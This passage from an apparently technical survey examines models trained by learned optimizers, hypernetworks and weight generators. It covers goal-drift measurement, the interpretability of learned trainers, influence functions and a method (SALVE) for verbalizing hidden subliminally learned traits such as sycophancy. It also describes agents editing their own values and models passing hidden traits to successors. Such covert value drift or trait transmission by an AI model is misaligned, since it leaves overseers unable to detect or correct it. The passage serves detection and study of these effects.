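The researchers then let the agents edit their own values on the contest problem. The openness score fell to 557,242 and the conservation score rose to 536,851, so the gap shrank to about a third of its former size. On a preliminary reading, most of the edited statements had become longer and more specific to the task. Self-editing moved the values away from what people had written, but didn't make them more extreme. Restoring the statement prevented this, though it did not undo choices that the agent had already built into its code.

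### Measuring drift from the start

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a measure that always compares the current system with the initial one, so that small changes add up. Their Goal Drift Index combines four differences between the two systems' answers:

GDI = 0.38·meaning + 0.29·distribution + 0.21·structure + 0.12·vocabulary

Each difference normally lies between 0 and 1. "Distribution" measures changes across a collection of answers, and "structure" covers features such as length and lists. If the differences are 0.3 for meaning, 0.4 for distribution, 0.5 for structure and 0.2 for vocabulary, the index is 0.36. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the index's weights to human judgments of drift on a small set of tasks. The process stops if the index exceeds 0.44.

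One experiment tested Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks, with up to 20 rounds of improvement. The model's weights stayed fixed, and each round only gave it a new prompt based on its last answer. Quality scores rose by 18.3% on programming, 16.8% on mathematics and 3.8% on truthfulness, with average drift between 0.32 and 0.35.

The low drift is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because the process stopped whenever drift crossed the limit and the researchers didn't run it without safeguards for comparison. They also give the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%. The index measures changes in text rather than goals, so a model could adopt a new goal without much measured drift if it kept writing in the same way. A better answer can also differ greatly from the original. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to the initial model offers no protection if that model is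 already misaligned.

### What carries over to learned trainers

The drift calculation applies to any chain, but nobody has measured the drift rates for behavior passed on by learned optimizers. In the two self-training experiments, researchers measured only how well the optimizers reduced loss. A later generation might, for instance, be more biased towards misleading features and still score well.

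For hypernetworks, the most relevant result is that progressive misalignment stopped when the teacher was frozen. The training target had been changing because of the choice of teacher, not the optimizer, which was AdamW. Doc-to-LoRA learns from a frozen language model, so its usual training lacks this source of drift. The risk would return if developers merged its adapters into the language model and used the merged model to teach the next hypernetwork. Errors also can't build up directly in the adapters of Wen and colleagues' agent, because each adapter replaces the last, although mistaken advice could carry over.

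The studies of identity, values and the Goal Drift Index are mainly relevant to language-model agents that train other models. They show how such agents might influence successive generations of models, but none tracked a change in weights from one generation to the next.

A direct test for learned optimizers would be fairly simple. Researchers could have each optimizer train its successor for ten generations, and use every generation to train the same small classifiers on images with a misleading feature, like the bright pixel described earlier. They would compare each generation's classifiers with the first generation's, at equal training loss, on images where the feature points to the wrong answer. Repeating the chain from several random starting points would show whether any change was consistent. To check whether self-training had caused the change, they could run a parallel chain meta-trained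 with Adam throughout.

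## Explaining a model whose trainer was also learned

Tests on successive generations can show that models have drifted without showing why. When a network did the training, part of the explanation lies inside that network. A model is opaque to the extent that people can't answer four questions about it:

1. What does the model compute?
2. Why did training produce these weights and not others that fit the data equally well?
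3. Which data caused a particular behavior?
4. What would the trainer do with a different model or dataset?

### Four trainers compared

A network trained with Adam is already hard to interpret, because people can read every weight and still not know what the network computes. But anyone with the code, data and random seed can replay the training run, trace each weight change to particular batches and check Adam's update formula by hand. Some proofs and long experience also suggest how Adam will behave in other training runs.

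People can also replay a run that used a learned optimizer, but they can't explain the reason for each weight update. With small_fc, each update depends on 197 numbers learned during meta-training. The trained model now depends on data from both the training batches and the meta-training tasks. To predict how the optimizer will behave in a new setting, people mostly have to test it. For example, it took a trial to find out that training with the scaled small_fc could diverge on a long run.

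With a hypernetwork such as Doc-to-LoRA, there is no adapter training run to replay, so explaining the adapter's weights means explaining how the hypernetwork's own weights produced them. Someone who suspects that a sentence in the input document is responsible for a behavior can easily delete it and generate a new adapter. The influence of the passages used to train the hypernetwork is harder to isolate, because they affect every adapter it generates.

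People can replay the denoising steps of a weight diffusion model, but these steps don't lower any loss on the target network's task, so they don't explain why the weights suit that task. The diffusion model is trained on checkpoints, each with its own dataset and training run. A generated network is easier to explain if it is a near-copy of one memorized checkpoint, because that checkpoint's dataset and training run then largely explain its weights.

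| Question | Adam | Learned optimizer | Hypernetwork | Weight diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model compute? | Partly answerable by examining it | Same | Same | Same |
| Why these weights? | Replay the run with a known formula | Replay the run, but a network chose each step | No run to replay | Replay shows denoising, not learning of the task |
| Which data? | Training examples | Training examples and meta-training tasks | The input, plus all the hypernetwork's training data | Checkpoints, plus the data behind them |
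| What would the trainer do elsewhere? | Some proofs and long experience | Mostly tests | Mostly tests | Mostly tests |

### Whether opacity accumulates

One could argue that opacity grows with every generation:

1. A full explanation of a model's weights includes an explanation of its trainer.
2. People can explain a learned trainer only in part.
3. In a chain, each trainer is itself the product of an earlier learned trainer.
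4. Therefore, each generation leaves more of the final model's origin unexplained.

Suppose each generation multiplies some effect by a factor that researchers can estimate to within 10%. Their estimate of the total effect could be 10% too high after one generation and 61% too high after five.

The conclusion doesn't hold for every chain. If later trainers work the same way as earlier ones, a single explanation may cover them all. A frozen hypernetwork that produces a thousand adapters also needs explaining only once.

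People can examine the final model however it was made. Two models with identical architectures and weights compute the same thing, so a long chain of models training models doesn't in itself make the final model's computation harder to study. This refutes the claim that every kind of opacity must accumulate. But examining the final model doesn't reveal which data caused a fault, or whether the trainer will produce the same fault in the next model.

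A model's history also matters because no examination is complete. When examining Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation models, for example, someone who knew about the teacher's preference for owls would have known to look for a hidden internal shift.

### Inside learned optimizers

The second premise allows for partial explanations, which can be quite extensive for small optimizers. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent optimizers on four small tasks: linear regression, a two-variable test function and two classifiers, the larger with 82,250 weights. The optimizers received only the gradient as input. Each beat Adam and two other hand-designed rules on its own task, even though the researchers had tuned those rules by choosing from 2,500 combinations of settings.

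Researchers examined what an optimizer was doing by plotting the weight change it would make for every possible gradient, given the current state of its memory. For plain gradient descent, this plot is a straight line whose slope depends on the learning rate. Momentum shifts the line up or down. Gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens its ends. The plots for the learned optimizers showed both the shift and the flattened ends.

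The researchers then looked for fixed points, states at which the memory stops changing if the gradient stays at zero. Near a fixed point, the network is almost linear, and its memory splits into components that each follow

vₖ₊₁ = βvₖ + αg + constant

This is the formula for momentum, apart from the constant. Here g is the gradient, β is the share of the old value that the component keeps, and α is a learning rate. One optimizer trained on linear regression relied on a single component, whose α and β matched the best settings for ordinary momentum. Running that component alone reproduced the whole optimizer's behavior almost exactly.

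Two of the four optimizers had also learned a learning-rate schedule. Even with the gradient held at zero, their memory changed in a way that first raised the learning rate and then lowered it. The optimizers also reduced the learning rate when gradients were large, as Adam does, but through a different mechanism.

In the optimizer for the larger classifier, very large gradients produced smaller steps than moderately large ones, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues couldn't find a purpose for this. They also didn't know how the mechanisms fit together overall. Their results show that people can recognize familiar techniques inside small optimizers, but VeLO would be much harder to analyze because it uses a separate small network for each weight matrix.

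### A rule short enough to read

Researchers can avoid much of this work by searching for readable rules in the first place. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, wrote optimizers as short programs built from 45 mathematical functions. Starting from AdamW, an evolutionary search inserted, deleted and altered statements at random and favored the programs that trained small models best. The search took about 3,000 TPU-days and led to Lion:

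u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

θ ← θ − η(u + λθ)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Here m is a running average of the gradient g, η is the learning rate and λ sets the weight decay. Suppose m is 10 and the current gradient is −18. The sum is 7.2, so u is 1 and, ignoring weight decay, the weight falls by η. The current gradient alone would have raised it. The average then becomes 9.72.

Making Lion readable took some manual work. Software removed the statements that had no effect on the output, which were about 70% of those in the evolved programs. Chen and colleagues then deleted an arcsine and a clipping step from the shorter program because this didn't reduce quality. They also noticed that three other statements together computed a sign.

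Lion performs well despite its simplicity. A vision transformer trained with Lion reached 77.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% with AdamW. Lion also trained a language model with 7.5 billion parameters, while the largest model successfully trained by a neural-network optimizer in the studies above had 1.3 billion. Language models trained with Lion had about the same loss as those trained with Adafactor, but did slightly better on other tests. On some large datasets, the difference between Lion and AdamW was not statistically significant.

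*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that also found sign-based updates, combined with parts of Adam, so Lion's use of the sign was probably not a fluke.

Even a readable rule can have effects that nobody has worked out. According to *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025), theorists showed in 2024, a year after Lion was published, that Lion minimizes the loss under the constraint that no weight exceeds 1/λ in size. This limit follows from the formula, in which the sign term can push a weight away from zero by at most η per step, while weight decay pulls it back by ηλ|θ|. The two balance when |θ| = 1/λ.

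### Turning a network into a formula

Another approach is to meta-train a network and then find a formula that imitates it. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, recorded a learned optimizer's inputs and updates and used a genetic algorithm to search for a matching formula. For an LSTM optimizer of the kind that Andrychowicz and colleagues built, one result was

Δθ = 0.013 · e^(−0.835·asinh(t)) · [erfc(sinh(gₜ) + Σᵢ cᵢ tanh(gₜ₋ᵢ)) − 1]

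The exponential shrinks the steps as time t increases. The sum over the latest 20 gradients acts as momentum. The function erfc lies between 0 and 2, so the bracket lies between −1 and 1, which stops large gradients from causing very large steps.

The formulas usually performed slightly worse than the networks. On a small digit classifier, replacing the network with its formula raised the loss from 0.08 to 0.09 for the best optimizer and from 0.19 to 0.33 for a weaker one, although results varied widely between runs. The best optimizer's formula accounted for 88% of the variance in the optimizer's updates. That figure may reflect the limits of the search as much as the complexity of the optimizer, since the same method reached only 89% for Adam. After further tuning on a larger network, the formula trained a ResNet-50 to 95.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.31% for the best SGD setting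 in the same table.

This method struggles when a rule has many inputs. Goldie and colleagues didn't try it on recurrent rules, because LPG's 19 inputs over 20 time steps would require a formula with 380 variables. They rate fitted formulas as more readable than neural networks but less readable than rules written by language models, partly because the formulas contain many constants whose meaning isn't obvious. Developers may therefore have to choose between a rule they can explain and one that uses more information, such as DiscoRL's meta-network.

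### Reading a model from its weights

Some networks take another model's weights as input and predict its properties. Han and colleagues describe systems that estimate a model's performance this way, or find suitable models in a large collection. Permutation symmetry complicates this task, as it does weight generation, and so does scaling symmetry. For example, multiplying the weights entering a batch-normalized layer by ten doesn't change what the network computes, so it shouldn't change the prediction. Newer systems build the permutation symmetry into their architecture or probe the network's responses instead.

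Performance is a coarse property, since even an accurate estimate of a maze agent's success rate wouldn't reveal whether the agent seeks doors or red things. Generated adapters may be easier to analyze in one respect, because SHINE's adapters mostly share a single direction, and studying that direction once could explain much of what they all do.

### Putting subliminal effects into words

A method from September 2026 can sometimes name a hidden trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, started with lists of numbers from a teacher whose system prompt s* gave it a favorite animal. They then looked for the prompt s that would make the original model most likely to produce the same numbers. The average loss for a prompt is

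E[−log p(y | x, s)] = constant + E[KL( p(y | x, s*) ‖ p(y | x, s) )]

where x is a request and y the teacher's response. The KL term is zero when s is the teacher's actual prompt and can't be negative, so with enough data no other prompt fits better.

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the researchers' method, SALVE, first uses gradient descent to find 128 vectors that take the place of a system prompt and make the data likely. The model's weights stay frozen. The researchers then ask the same model to repeat its system prompt. The model writes several versions of each sentence, and a search keeps those that best fit a sample of the data.

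SALVE identified the correct animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that also turns learned vectors into text succeeded in 7 runs, and seven other methods all failed every time. SALVE also found the trait in data that hadn't changed the student. The data can therefore contain a trait that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't pass on, although a different training setup might.

The method was much less reliable when the researchers gave the teacher its preference by changing its internal activations instead of its prompt. In about a third of those runs, the search's candidates included a prompt with the right animal, but the search didn't select it. Hu and colleagues also tested preference data selected to make models sycophantic. One recovered prompt included an instruction to avoid saying anything negative about people, followed by unrelated text about carbohydrates. Others missed the trait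 altogether. A prompt is a much cruder description than a set of weights, so it may capture only the strongest effect. All the data came from experiments designed to produce hidden effects, so the success rate on ordinary data is unknown.

Researchers could adapt this method to hypernetworks by collecting answers from a model with a generated adapter and searching for a prompt that makes the base model give the same answers. Hu and colleagues suggest using prompts to describe the difference between any two models. For Doc-to-LoRA, an ideal search should recover something close to the source document. Any unrelated instruction in the recovered prompt would be worth investigating.

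### Tracing behavior to data

Naming a trait doesn't identify the examples that caused it. The standard tool for this is the influence function, which estimates how a model's weights would change if one example were missing from training:

θ without z ≈ θ + H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on example z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Suppose a model has one weight w and learns from the values 1, 2 and 6, with a loss of (w − z)²/2 for each. The best w is the average of the values, 3. For the value 6, the gradient is −3 and H is 3, so the estimated weight without that example is 2, but the true weight is 1.5. The approximation improves when each example is a smaller part of the data.

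A learned trainer adds more links to the calculation. Mitsuka, Golestan and colleagues (2025), in *TLXML*, estimate how meta-training task j affects a trained model's loss L as

(∂L/∂θ) · (∂θ/∂ω) · I(j)

where I(j) is the task's effect on the trainer's parameters ω. If a task shifted one trainer parameter by 0.01, each unit of that parameter changes a model weight by 2, and each unit of that weight changes the loss by 5, then the task changed the loss by 0.1. Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Data Influence in Meta Learning*, found that estimates are inaccurate if they ignore how the trained model's weights depend on the trainer.

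The calculation soon takes a lot of computation. For a model with p weights and a trainer with q, the exact version takes on the order of pq² operations, and an approximation by Mitsuka and colleagues reduces this to pq. The approximation reduces the number of operations from about 4 × 10¹⁰ to 2 × 10⁸ for small_fc and a million-weight model, and from about 4 × 10²³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ for a hypernetwork of 600 million weights and a million-weight adapter.

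Both teams studied meta-learning methods such as MAML, not weight generators. With a hypernetwork, every training passage contributes to the same weights, so the cause of one adapter's behavior may be spread over millions of passages. With a diffusion model, the calculation would have to go back through the denoising steps to the checkpoints it was trained on, then through each checkpoint's training run to data that the generator's developers may not have.

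In their estimates, Mitsuka and colleagues also ignore directions in which the trainer's parameters can change without affecting its loss. Where training ends up along those directions depends on the starting point and the learning algorithm. If one learned optimizer trains another, the estimates would therefore miss how the first affects which of several equally good optimizers it produces.

### Records of provenance

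Good records would let researchers answer some of these questions again. For a generated model, the records should identify the base model, the exact version of the generator and its input, including any random seed. They should also list the data, teacher and optimizer used to train the generator. If the generator is a diffusion model, they would need the same information about each checkpoint in its training set.

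With these records, people could regenerate the weights, change one factor at a time and compare the results. If a teacher turned out to have a harmful trait, they could find every hypernetwork that learned from it and every adapter those hypernetworks produced. They would also know which related traits to test for.

The records could include estimates of each training task's influence on the trainer. Mitsuka and colleagues point out that once someone has calculated these, later explanations no longer need the original tasks. Storing them for 1,000 tasks would take 197,000 numbers for small_fc, but 600 billion for a hypernetwork with 600 million weights. Even with complete records, explaining why a generator turns a given document into a particular adapter would still require studying the generator itself.
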